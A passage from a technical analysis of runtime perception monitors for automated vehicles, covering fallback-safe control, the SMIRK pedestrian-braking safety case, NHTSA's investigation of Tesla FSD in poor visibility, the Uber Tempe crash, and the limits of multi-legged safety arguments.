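Sinha and colleagues, whose calibration method appeared in the section on theory, specify the response in advance. Their fallback-safe control ensures that the vehicle can still reach safety when a warning comes. It works as follows:

1. The engineer sets a limit on the perception error that the controller can tolerate. For the simulated aircraft on a runway, this was 1.3 metres sideways and 7 degrees in heading.
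2. The engineer defines a set of safe states in which the vehicle can remain without the perception network. For the aircraft, this meant standing still.
3. At every time step, the controller calculates a normal plan and an exit plan. The exit plan must reach a safe state within a fixed number of steps, whatever errors within the limit and disturbances such as wind occur. It may use only measurements that don't depend on the network, such as speed.
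4. Both plans must begin with the same command. If there is no warning, the vehicle carries out that command and the controller plans again.
5. If the monitor raises a warning, the vehicle follows the exit plan from the previous step and then stays in the safe state.

If no exit plan would work at the current speed, the controller has to slow down beforehand. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a simulated drone that had to cross a road but could land safely only on either side. The drone slowed down and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A drone that looked for an exit only after its vision had failed came down on the road. The simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

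The plan is mathematically guaranteed to keep the vehicle safe before and after the warning if perception errors stay within the limit until the warning, the model of the vehicle's motion is correct, disturbances stay within their assumed range, and the backup measurements are accurate. The monitor must raise the warning no later than the first time step at which the error exceeds the limit, but it doesn't have to predict the failure seconds ahead.

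The complete system is only as reliable as that warning. For each run, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is at least

1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − TV

where δ is the miss rate used to calibrate the monitor and N is the number of calibration runs that contained an excessive perception error. TV, the total variation distance, measures from 0 to 1 how much the errors in use differ from those in calibration. With δ = 8%, N = 49 and no difference, the guarantee is 90%. If a fifth of the errors in use come from a kind of scene missing from the calibration runs and the rest match, TV is 0.2 and the guarantee falls to 70%.

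Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system on the aircraft, with an autoencoder as the monitor and braking as the fallback. They calibrated it on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others from the same mixture of weather and times of day. The share of missed warnings stayed below the calculated limit at every setting. With the limit at 5%, there were almost no false alarms. With a guaranteed safety of 90%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where it braked, it would otherwise have left the runway.

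A road vehicle would be harder to protect this way. Overlooking a trailer exceeds the error limit as soon as the network should have detected it, so the controller can't allow for it as it would for a small position error. The monitor has to flag the miss at that moment, which is again a novelty detection problem. Stopping is also less safe in a motorway lane than on a taxi run, because another car may hit the stopped vehicle. The exit plan might have to get the vehicle to the hard shoulder without the perception network, which would require other sensors to locate the lane and nearby traffic. The method also has no way to return to normal driving after a warning, so every false alarm would end the journey.

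## A complete published safety case with a novelty detector: SMIRK

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that, like the aircraft of Sinha and colleagues, runs only in a simulator. A warning from SMIRK's novelty detector prevents the car from braking, whereas a warning from the aircraft's monitor makes it brake. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published SMIRK's complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, together with its code, images and test results. They believe it is the first fully open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. Anyone can therefore check the numbers, some of which are less reassuring than the title suggests.

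### From radar echo to brakes

The team deliberately chose a very small ODD. The car drives on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. A human drives the car, and SMIRK only brakes in an emergency:

1. The radar reports an object. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the software passes the current camera image to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector.
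2. YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian. If it draws no box, the car doesn't brake.
3. If it draws a box, the contents go to an autoencoder, which rebuilds familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold, SMIRK rejects the detection and the car doesn't brake.
4. A set of simple rules rejects implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

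The team's hazard analysis is why the autoencoder cancels braking instead of triggering it. A missed pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. "Ghost braking", or braking for something that isn't a pedestrian, can also kill, and the driver can't counteract it. SMIRK must therefore brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team turned this condition into requirements to identify pedestrians and to reject false detections on input that doesn't resemble the training data.

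### Where the autoencoder sits in the argument

The safety case follows AMLAS, the guidance from York, and rests on 34 documents and other items of evidence. Its GSN diagrams use the autoencoder in two places. The requirements argument has a goal that the pedestrian recognition component rejects unfamiliar input to avoid ghost braking. The solution for this goal is the "safety cage", the team's name for the autoencoder and the checks around it. The deployment argument has two more goals, that SMIRK sufficiently monitors erroneous inputs and outputs and that it responds to them acceptably. The safety cage supports both, and the acceptable response is to leave control of the car to the driver.

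A GSN solution should point to evidence, but the solution for ghost braking points to a component, SMIRK's autoencoder. The autoencoder's presence doesn't show that it rejects the right inputs. The measurements that could show this appear elsewhere in the argument, among the verification results.

The goal about erroneous outputs also covers errors that the autoencoder can't catch. Like any monitor that checks only bounding boxes, it can't warn about a pedestrian whom YOLOv5 misses.

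### Guarding against false braking and flagging unknown hazards

The same novelty score can serve two purposes, and its errors have opposite consequences:

| | Guard against false braking | Flag unknown hazards |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor examines | Detections that would make the car brake | Any input on which perception may be wrong, including overlooked objects |
| Response to a warning | Cancel the braking | Slow down, stop or hand over |
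| If it flags a real pedestrian | The car may hit the pedestrian | The car slows down needlessly |
| If it fails to flag an unfamiliar object | The car may brake for a traffic cone | The car may hit the object |

SMIRK's monitor is of the first kind. Lowering its threshold makes it reject more unfamiliar objects, but also more pedestrians. In a monitor of the second kind, the same change would catch more hazards but also cause more needless braking. Goal G1 in the example safety case requires a warning when perception fails, so a developer can't cite SMIRK's success at rejecting cones as evidence for it.

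The overturned trailer shows how much the two purposes differ. If YOLOv5 mistook one of its axles for a pedestrian, the car would rightly brake. But the autoencoder might then cancel the braking because an axle doesn't look like a pedestrian. SMIRK would have met its requirement, and the car would hit the trailer unless the driver or another system intervened. Borg and colleagues assume that the car has other systems, for example to detect large animals. But the argument also relies on the driver to intervene, and that part wouldn't apply to a driverless vehicle.

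### Results on test images

The team generated all images in the simulator, using eight human figures and five geometric shapes. It kept the figures and shapes in separate datasets:

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
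| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the detector led the tests on the verification data. The next table gives the results for both test sets within 80 metres. It counts each image with a missed pedestrian as one miss, so one person can account for many misses.

| | Internal, YOLOv5 alone | Internal, with autoencoder | Verification, YOLOv5 alone | Verification, with autoencoder |
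|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections | 444 | 13 | 330 | 23 |
| False detections per image (limit 0.1%) | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On the internal test data, YOLOv5 alone failed the requirement on false detections. Adding the autoencoder brought the rate well below the limit and caused only 20 more missed pedestrians. The autoencoder rejected every shape. The 13 remaining false detections were of real pedestrians, so braking would have been correct. They counted as false because the boxes overlapped too little with the labelled positions.

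On the verification data, the autoencoder again rejected every shape. It also removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, about nine for every false detection removed. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK still met all its requirements.

That conclusion is doubtful for the requirement on consecutive misses. Under the requirement as written, a five-frame sequence fails if SMIRK misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame, and at most 1% of sequences may fail. The results tables use a limit of 3% instead, with no explanation for the difference. YOLOv5 alone met both limits. With the autoencoder, 2.3% of sequences failed, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

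### The construction worker

The additional misses were unevenly spread across the three pedestrians in the verification data. The woman accounted for 13, the child for 203 and the construction worker for 2,546, or 92%. The construction worker is the only man in the verification data, but the results table lists him under "males", which hides the problem. The man in the internal test data accounted for only 10 additional misses.

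His work clothes are a plausible cause. The autoencoder was trained on images of three people in casual or business clothes, so it may reconstruct work clothes poorly. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, where clothing is visible in more detail.

The paper doesn't give the worker's miss rate within 50 metres, but the data allow an estimate. The team ran every pedestrian figure through the same 616 scripted scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the roughly 87,000 pedestrian images at that range. The autoencoder would have rejected him in about 9% of them. SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians within 50 metres is 7%, but it applies to all pedestrians together. The woman and the child brought the average down to 3.2%, so SMIRK passed.

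A separate requirement is that SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 50 metres regardless of their appearance. Borg and colleagues checked the children's results separately against the numerical limits but didn't do the same for the worker. Their log of known errors covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the autoencoder's weakness at close range, but not the worker.

The two main requirements conflict for the construction worker. SMIRK should brake for him because he is a pedestrian, but the autoencoder should reject him because he looks different from the training data. Adding construction workers to the training images would probably fix this example, but the next person in unfamiliar clothing could cause the same conflict. The construction worker was not an unusual case, since the team had listed road workers among the people in the ODD.

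### Five shapes as the unknown world

The evidence that the autoencoder rejects unknown objects comes from very few objects. Judging by the totals in the results tables, only 1,000 images in each test set came from scenarios with shapes. Over all distances, YOLOv5 mistook the cone or sphere for a pedestrian in about 69% of their 1,000 images, and the cube or pyramid in about 46% of theirs.

The rate of false detections per image understates this problem because shapes appear in less than 1% of the images. Even if YOLOv5 had mistaken every shape for a pedestrian, the rate on the internal test data would have been only about 0.7%. The limit of 0.1% would allow false detections on roughly 14% of the shape images. The same detector would have a much higher rate on a road with more cones.

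The autoencoder corrected all of these errors, but the images showed only four shapes, in scenarios that differed only in distance and direction of crossing. Even if the four shapes were a random sample of the objects on country roads, a monitor that missed half of all kinds of object would still have about a 6% chance of rejecting all four. The sample was also far from random, because the simulator's catalogue offered only a few basic shapes. A deer or a scarecrow might look more like a pedestrian than a cube does.

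The team used the fifth shape, the cylinder, during development. They trained YOLOv5 with images of cylinders as examples of non-pedestrians, and Borg and colleagues found these images essential for telling people from shapes. The cylinder also influenced both thresholds. The team set YOLOv5's confidence threshold at 0.448, which kept false detections per image safely below 0.1% on the validation images, the part of the development data set aside for such choices. With cones and spheres, the rate rose to 0.42%, so a threshold that worked for one unknown shape failed for others.

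The team set the autoencoder's threshold on mean squared reconstruction error to 0.004, which rejected roughly as many validation images as there were outliers (presumably the images with cylinders). About 0.23% of the development images showed a cylinder, which would be about 64 of the 27,843 validation images. If the threshold rejects 64 images and ten of them show pedestrians, ten images with cylinders must pass. The rule therefore balances the number of errors of each kind, although missing a pedestrian and braking for a cylinder do different amounts of harm. The threshold also depends on how many cylinder images the team included. With more of them, the same rule would have set a lower threshold and rejected more pedestrians.

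### Off within 10 metres, and no second chance

SMIRK ignores the autoencoder for objects closer than 10 metres. In the validation images, pedestrians and cylinders at close range had overlapping reconstruction errors, so no threshold could separate them. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images. They also considered cut-offs of 20 and 30 metres. The two classes separated well beyond 30 metres, but a cut-off there would have left more detections unchecked.

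Within 10 metres, YOLOv5 and the simple rules decide without the autoencoder. This makes ghost braking more likely but removes the risk that the autoencoder will reject a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front of the car. It doesn't help a pedestrian whom the autoencoder has already rejected further away, because SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" and keeps an object rejected whatever later images show.

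The team justifies this rule by the ODD, which allows only one object to be present. The rule prevents a cone from triggering the brakes after the autoencoder has correctly rejected it. But one wrong rejection of a pedestrian before braking starts also prevents braking for the rest of the encounter. If the autoencoder rejects the construction worker in 9% of images, and the first image it checks is typical, SMIRK would fail to brake for him in 9% of encounters. Without the rule, SMIRK could check the next image a tenth of a second later. This would help only if the rejection was brief, and the increase in sequences with several misses suggests that many weren't.

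The danger depends on speed. A car at 70 km/h is 78 metres from a stationary pedestrian when the time to collision falls to four seconds, and the autoencoder added no misses between 50 and 80 metres. Below 45 km/h, the first check takes place within 50 metres, where all the additional misses occurred. The first check can also fall within 50 metres at higher speeds if someone steps into the car's path late.

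### System tests

The team then tested the whole system in the simulator. They selected 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, so that every pair of conditions, such as a running pedestrian and a fast car, occurred at least once. They also ran a second version of each scenario with the numerical values changed by up to 10%.

In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, the car braked from 11 to about 3 metres per second before it hit a pedestrian who had started 15 metres away. In the second, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed had dropped only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit her. Half a second of hard braking would have reduced the speed by about 3.5 metres per second, so the brakes can hardly have acted before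 the impact. Both scenarios still count as passes because the requirement is only to start braking.

SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it also passed the altered scenarios. The software took at most 52 milliseconds per image, within the 100 available at ten frames a second.

These tests were unlikely to reveal the problem with the construction worker. He appeared in four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, and three of those started within 50 metres, which makes six relevant runs counting the altered versions. If each run had a 9% chance of a wrong rejection, all six would pass 57% of the time. The larger set of still images was better at exposing this error, but only if the results were split by pedestrian.

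### The team's own limits and lessons

Borg and colleagues consider the lack of variety among non-pedestrians the main weakness of simulated data. The simulator contains only what someone puts there, so the images lack the signs, animals and shadows that a camera on a real road would record by accident. They leave open how developers should specify such examples for synthetic data. They also gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all shapes another, and acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system tests.

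At first, the autoencoder received the whole camera image. This was promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a shape changed the reconstruction error too little, as a distant pedestrian would with any detector that scores a whole frame. The team therefore switched to the contents of YOLOv5's bounding box and tried three ways of fitting them into a square, of which stretching worked best. This let SMIRK reject shapes, but it lost a promising check on whether the car had left its ODD. Borg and colleagues expect future systems to combine different parts of the image.

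They also warn that the usual counts for object detectors confuse people. For example, a badly placed box around a real pedestrian counts as a false positive, even though braking for that pedestrian would be right. Project members took a long time to agree on what the terms meant. Anyone assessing a safety case should therefore check what each false positive showed.

RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for SMIRK, says on its project page, *SMIRK*, that the safety case covers only the new problems that machine learning brings and assumes that everything else complies with ISO 26262. RISE also forbids using SMIRK in real vehicles. Industry partners were so worried about liability, even for a simulator demonstration, that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. The same worry would help explain why companies don't publish safety cases for their products.

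### A later argument with an ensemble monitor

*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023), a later assurance argument from Fraunhofer IKS, uses an ensemble to detect potentially unsafe states. It requires a monitor to recognise novelty that increases risk, early enough to bring the system into a safe state. SMIRK's autoencoder has the opposite role, since it only has to prevent false braking.

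Their agents move around a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares, and learn by trial and error. The monitor measures how much the agents disagree about the next move. Disagreement can be harmless, for example if two routes are equally good, so the monitor subtracts the disagreement found in the most similar familiar situation. What remains should reflect a lack of training. Eilers and colleagues also look for "defeaters", reasons the safety argument might fail, and try to rule them out one by one. Looking for defeaters might have led the SMIRK team to ask which pedestrians the autoencoder would mistake for anomalies.

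Eilers and colleagues conclude that their monitor can meet the requirements of an assurance argument. Their evidence comes from a gridworld without cameras or traffic, and they don't present a complete safety case. SMIRK has a complete safety case and evidence from a setting closer to real driving, but its developers make a weaker claim about its monitor.

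## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

Most public evidence about missing warnings on real roads comes from crash investigations. The most relevant investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and its "degradation detection system" is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs them and warn the driver. This makes it a runtime monitor with the driver as its fallback.

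### Nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility

On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas. The opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a car entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The alleged problem at that stage was that FSD's "engineering controls" didn't react appropriately to poor visibility.

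On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The new summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), narrows the alleged defect to a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA is therefore investigating the monitor itself, though it hasn't yet concluded that there is a defect. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

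In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA doesn't say how many crashes had no alert and how many had a late one. The difference hardly matters for goal G3 in the example safety case, because by the earlier calculation, a car that brakes by itself at 100 km/h needs a warning almost three seconds before impact, and a driver who first has to understand the situation needs an earlier one.

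Tesla also knew about these conditions and did not have to anticipate a strange object, since the monitor exists to detect glare, fog and dust. The crashes therefore count against even the second of the five claims described earlier, that a monitor removes a measured share of errors under named shifts, unless Tesla can show that the share is high.

NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If a car has been in the lane for several seconds and then disappears from the software's output without turning off the road, something is probably wrong, even if the image looks good. This warning sign is absent when FSD never detected the vehicle.

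A driver can often see fog. But a camera facing a low sun may fail to detect the car ahead while the driver, with the visor down, still sees it and has no reason to suspect that FSD has missed it. In a later letter to Tesla, NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

### What a later update might have changed

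Tesla developed the degradation detection system when it began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The crash had happened seven months earlier, on 28 November 2023.

Tesla's own analysis indicates that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It probably wouldn't have affected the other six, and even in those three it might not have given a timely warning. Three in nine is at best the share of the older system's failures that the update would repair. It isn't the update's detection rate, because the sample includes only crashes that happened without the update. If the older system missed 10% of dangerous failures, repairing a third of those would reduce the missed-warning rate to 6.7%. If it missed 60%, the rate would fall to 40%. Nine crashes are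 also too few to estimate the share repaired with any precision.

A driver may miss a warning because of how the car presents it, even when the monitor has correctly detected poor visibility. Tests of a system like this should therefore count only the warnings that drivers notice in time. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any studies behind the change.

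Tesla has also tried to improve the cameras' performance in glare. NHTSA's companion summary of the same title, which closed the preliminary evaluation, cites Tesla's statement on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation. If so, the monitor has fewer errors to catch, but the change would not obviously help in fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

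### What NHTSA has asked for

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, asking for much of what an assessor would need to judge the monitor (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The original deadline was 12 August, but NHTSA later extended it to 23 September for eight of the requests (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

| NHTSA's request | What an answer would show | Due |
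|---|---|---|
| Counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the "Vision Failsafe" | Missed-warning and false alarm rates on Tesla's test data | 12 August |
| Time from the first sight of an obscurity to recognition, alert and disengagement | Whether warnings leave enough time | 12 August |
| Conditions that the system cannot recognise | Known causes of silent failure | 12 August |
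| Miles driven each month, by driving mode | How much drivers use FSD | 12 August |
| Confidence threshold for each alert | Where Tesla set the trade-off between misses and false alarms | 23 September |
| Alerts before each crash, and the time from the last alert to the crash | Which failures were silent and which warnings came late | 23 September |
| Changes made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and any trade-offs | Whether fewer false alarms meant more missed warnings | 23 September |

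In its requests, NHTSA asks for training data and a classification threshold for both versions of the failsafe, which suggests that a trained classifier recognises fog, glare and dust. Such a classifier would be closer to the monitor of image properties in the runway experiment than to an ensemble or dropout. But Tesla hasn't published its detection method, so the investigation can't show whether any particular technique from the research literature works in a car.

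The answers may not become public either. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (August 2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, leaving no public version. For another submission, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked information confidential "in perpetuity". The investigation was still ongoing when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it in October 2026.

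One of the letter's requests is for Tesla to explain what happened to missed warnings when it reduced false ones. On the same day as the letter, NHTSA closed an evaluation covering 695,000 Teslas, opened over unexpected braking. The agency cited a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA hasn't linked the two cases, but a manufacturer whose customers complain about needless braking has a reason to raise its thresholds.

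### Why nine crashes give no missed-warning rate

To calculate a missed-warning rate, NHTSA would need the number of dangerous perception failures that triggered a timely warning as well as the number that didn't. Crash reports contain almost none of the first group, because a driver who gets a timely warning usually avoids the crash. Even with an excellent monitor, therefore, the warning would be late or missing in most of the reported crashes that involved these failures.

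If one in 1,000 failures without a timely warning ended in a crash that came to NHTSA's attention, nine crashes would imply about 9,000 missed warnings. The same nine crashes would be consistent with a missed-warning rate of 50% if the system warned in time on another 9,000 occasions, or 1% if it did so on 891,000.

NHTSA could use the mileage it has requested to calculate crashes per mile, which is useful but doesn't measure how well the monitor detects poor visibility. Most of those miles will have been driven in good visibility, where the monitor had nothing to detect, and NHTSA hasn't asked Tesla to report the miles in fog or glare separately.

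Total mileage can also mislead as evidence about rare situations. The letter quotes a Tesla post saying that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". This claim of a safe response to unknown inputs is the strongest of the five, and the post doesn't state a rate for it. The fleet's mileage, which includes manual driving, shows that Tesla's cars pass many strange scenes, but not that the software recognises them or that anyone has checked what it did.

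The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Only seven of the nine crashes have report numbers under the Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automation. The summary attributes the reports of the other two to the manufacturer. NHTSA was also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

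Late crash reports add to the problem. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla in October 2025 after receiving numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Senator Markey's office (2026) has since complained of "dangerous gaps" in NHTSA's data on automated vehicles, citing a Reuters investigation.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

A much earlier crash shows that a perception system can produce signs of trouble that no one has designed a response to. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's recorded data and published its report in 2019.

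The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. By the calculation used above for 100 km/h, a car at about 45 mph needs roughly 2.3 seconds of warning to stop in time, so the first detection came early enough.

The repeated changes of class were a form of disagreement, over time rather than between members of an ensemble. A monitor could have counted them and slowed the car, since something was clearly in the road, whatever its class. Instead, each time the class changed, Uber's software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, and so lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. When the software finally detected an emergency, another rule delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. The audible alert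 came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Better uncertainty estimates alone would probably not have prevented this crash. The software had an indication that its classification was unreliable, but its designers had not programmed it to brake in response. The vehicle was experimental, so its software provides little evidence about current systems. Investigators could establish the sequence of events only because the vehicle had recorded each detection and classification, which crash reports alone do not contain.

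### Why disengagement counts hide silent failures

Developers of automated vehicles often count disengagements, the occasions when the system hands over control or a driver takes it back. A disengagement happens only if the monitor or the driver notices a problem, or thinks there is one, so the count leaves out failures that neither notices. Fewer disengagements per mile therefore do not necessarily mean progress.

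Two hypothetical systems each make 100 dangerous perception errors over the same distance. When the monitor misses an error, the driver notices and takes over half the time.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with a warning | 90 | 10 |
| False alarms that lead to a handover | 50 | 5 |
| Errors that only the driver notices | 5 | 45 |
| **Disengagements** | **145** | **60** |
| Errors that nobody notices in time | 5 | 45 |
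| **Missed-warning rate** | **10%** | **90%** |

System B has fewer than half as many disengagements as System A but nine times as many unnoticed errors. Its disengagement count is lower because its monitor is worse. A developer could also reduce the count by making drivers less attentive, because they would notice fewer errors.

Tesla says that version 15 of FSD improves a "critical intervention" metric by a factor of 25, according to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*, but has not disclosed the absolute data. The same version monitors driver attention less strictly in the faster driving profiles, and drivers who watch less closely may intervene less often. The improvement may be real, and Tesla may have measured it in a way that accounts for this. Without the data and a definition of a critical intervention, nobody outside the company can tell how much of any drop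 in interventions comes from better driving and how much from less attentive drivers.

### What vehicles would have to record

NHTSA wants the software version, the alerts and the time from the last alert to impact for each crash. Keeping the same record for ordinary drives would supply the denominator missing from the crash data. The record would also have to include the monitor's score even when no alert appears, because a log of alerts can't show when a score fell just below the threshold. Recording ten four-byte scores a second takes 144 kilobytes an hour. Video and sensor data take far more space, so a manufacturer would have to save them for only a sample of drives.

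The manufacturer should choose that sample without using the monitor, for the reason given in the section on theory. It could use weather reports and the position of the sun to find stretches of road where fog or glare was likely, then select some at random. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 such stretches and find 100 in which the software overlooked or lost a vehicle that mattered. If the monitor gave a timely warning in 60 of those 100, its missed-warning rate in those conditions is 40%, a figure that crash reports cannot provide, however many are collected.

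Software could do much of the checking afterwards, from recordings. A parked truck that is hard to recognise at 80 metres is usually easy to recognise at 20, so the software can go back through the earlier frames and mark where the network should already have detected it. This doesn't work for objects that the network fails to recognise even at close range, and people would have to review some recordings in full to find those. Moments when a driver brakes hard without an alert are also worth reviewing, though drivers sometimes brake for reasons unrelated to perception.

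Without such records, even crashes may be hard to investigate. NHTSA earlier analyzed 956 crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system. It found 211 in which the front of the car had struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and set aside 131 as indeterminate. The 211 include the collisions with emergency vehicles that had prompted the investigation, but readers can't tell from the count how often the software had registered any difficulty before impact.

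## How much a warning adds as a second argument leg

A manufacturer that kept the records described above could measure how often its monitor warns when the perception network is wrong. That rate, not the score on prepared anomalies, determines how much the monitor adds to the safety case.

### Failures that coincide

Suppose a network overlooks an object in 1% of encounters, where an encounter is one object in the car's path, counted once however many frames it appears in. In tests, the monitor flags 95% of anomalies. If its failures have nothing to do with the network's, 5% of the missed objects pass without a warning, which is 0.05% of all encounters. The general formula is:

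P(miss and no warning) = P(miss) × P(no warning | miss)

If the monitor catches only 60% of the objects that the network misses, the result is 0.4%, or eight times as many.

The catch rate can drop this far simply because some encounters are hard for both the network and the monitor. The table shows 100,000 invented encounters. The third column counts those in which the monitor would give no warning if the network missed the object.

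| | Network misses | Monitor would stay silent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 easy encounters | 100 | 600 | 1 |
| 10,000 hard encounters | 900 | 4,400 | 396 |
| **All** | **1,000 (1%)** | **5,000 (5%)** | **397 (0.4%)** |

Within each row, the failures are independent. The dependence comes entirely from mixing easy and hard encounters.

A monitor that shares training labels, features or a camera with the network is likely to perform poorly in the same encounters. Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional safety monitors check the system's decisions but often rely on perception's output without checking it. Such a monitor would approve a path through the overturned trailer if that output showed an empty lane.

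Suppose that some misses have a cause that also prevents the monitor from flagging them, and that the monitor catches 95% of the rest. If it catches 60% of misses overall, about 37% of misses have such a shared cause. Raising the monitor's catch rate on the rest from 95% to 99% would reduce unflagged misses only from 0.4% to 0.375% of encounters. Halving the proportion of misses with a shared cause would reduce unflagged misses to 0.225%. A developer in this position should therefore look for a monitor that fails for different reasons before trying to raise the existing monitor's benchmark score.

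Some risk models already include this kind of dependence. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives the driving policy, the software that decides how the car drives, a failure rate that depends on whether perception failed. In some of its experiments, the policy fails at a rate of 0.001 after a perception failure and 0.000001 or 0.00001 after a correct and timely detection. These rates are assumed, so they don't show how strong the dependence is in a real car.

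### Doubts that coincide

Even a measured catch rate rests on assumptions, and the assumptions behind two argument legs can both be wrong at once. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) worked out how much a second leg helps when this can happen, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. Earlier, the safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had used two legs to support a claim about how often its protection software might fail.

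Let α be the chance that the claim is false although the evidence is favourable and the assumptions are true, and let *p* be the chance that the assumptions are false. A cautious assessor counts the claim as false whenever the assumptions are. For a single leg, this gives

doubt ≤ *p* + α(1 − *p*)

If the monitor passes the 299-error test for goal G2, α is 5%. If the assessor also thinks there is a 10% chance that the test errors don't resemble errors on the road, the total doubt is 14.5%. Ten times as many test errors would make α negligible, but the doubt would still be 10%, because more images of the same kind can't show whether the test errors resemble those on the road.

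A second leg can reduce this remaining doubt. Let *r* be the chance that the assumptions of both legs are false. If two sound legs give no more confidence than one, which is a cautious assumption, then

doubt ≤ *r* + α(1 − *r*)

Bloomfield and Littlewood set both α and *p* to 10%, so one leg gives 81% confidence:

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
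| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% |

They consider independence unrealistic. Testers who discover that their tests don't represent real use have reason to suspect that they misunderstood other things too. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that even physicists, who check one another's work worldwide, were overconfident about the accuracy of physical constants for more than a century.

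Their formula applies to legs that each support the same claim, but a monitor's catch rate doesn't limit the number of silent failures unless the safety case also limits the total number of errors. The lesson about shared assumptions still applies, because the network's error rate and the monitor's catch rate may both look too favourable if a developer measures them on the same unrepresentative images.

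### When more evidence lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled the dependence in more detail. In their example, one leg is a set of failure-free tests and the other is a proof that the software meets its specification. The tests are misleading if the oracle, the means of judging whether an output is right, is faulty. The proof is misleading if the specification is wrong. In a perception safety case, the image labels serve as the oracle, and the list of objects the car must detect is part of the specification. A team that forgot about overturned trailers would probably get both the labels and the list wrong.

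In one of their calculations, each leg alone left a doubt of 12%, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%. In another calculation, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong. The final doubt was 0.02% if the oracle was always right when the specification was wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle was always wrong too.

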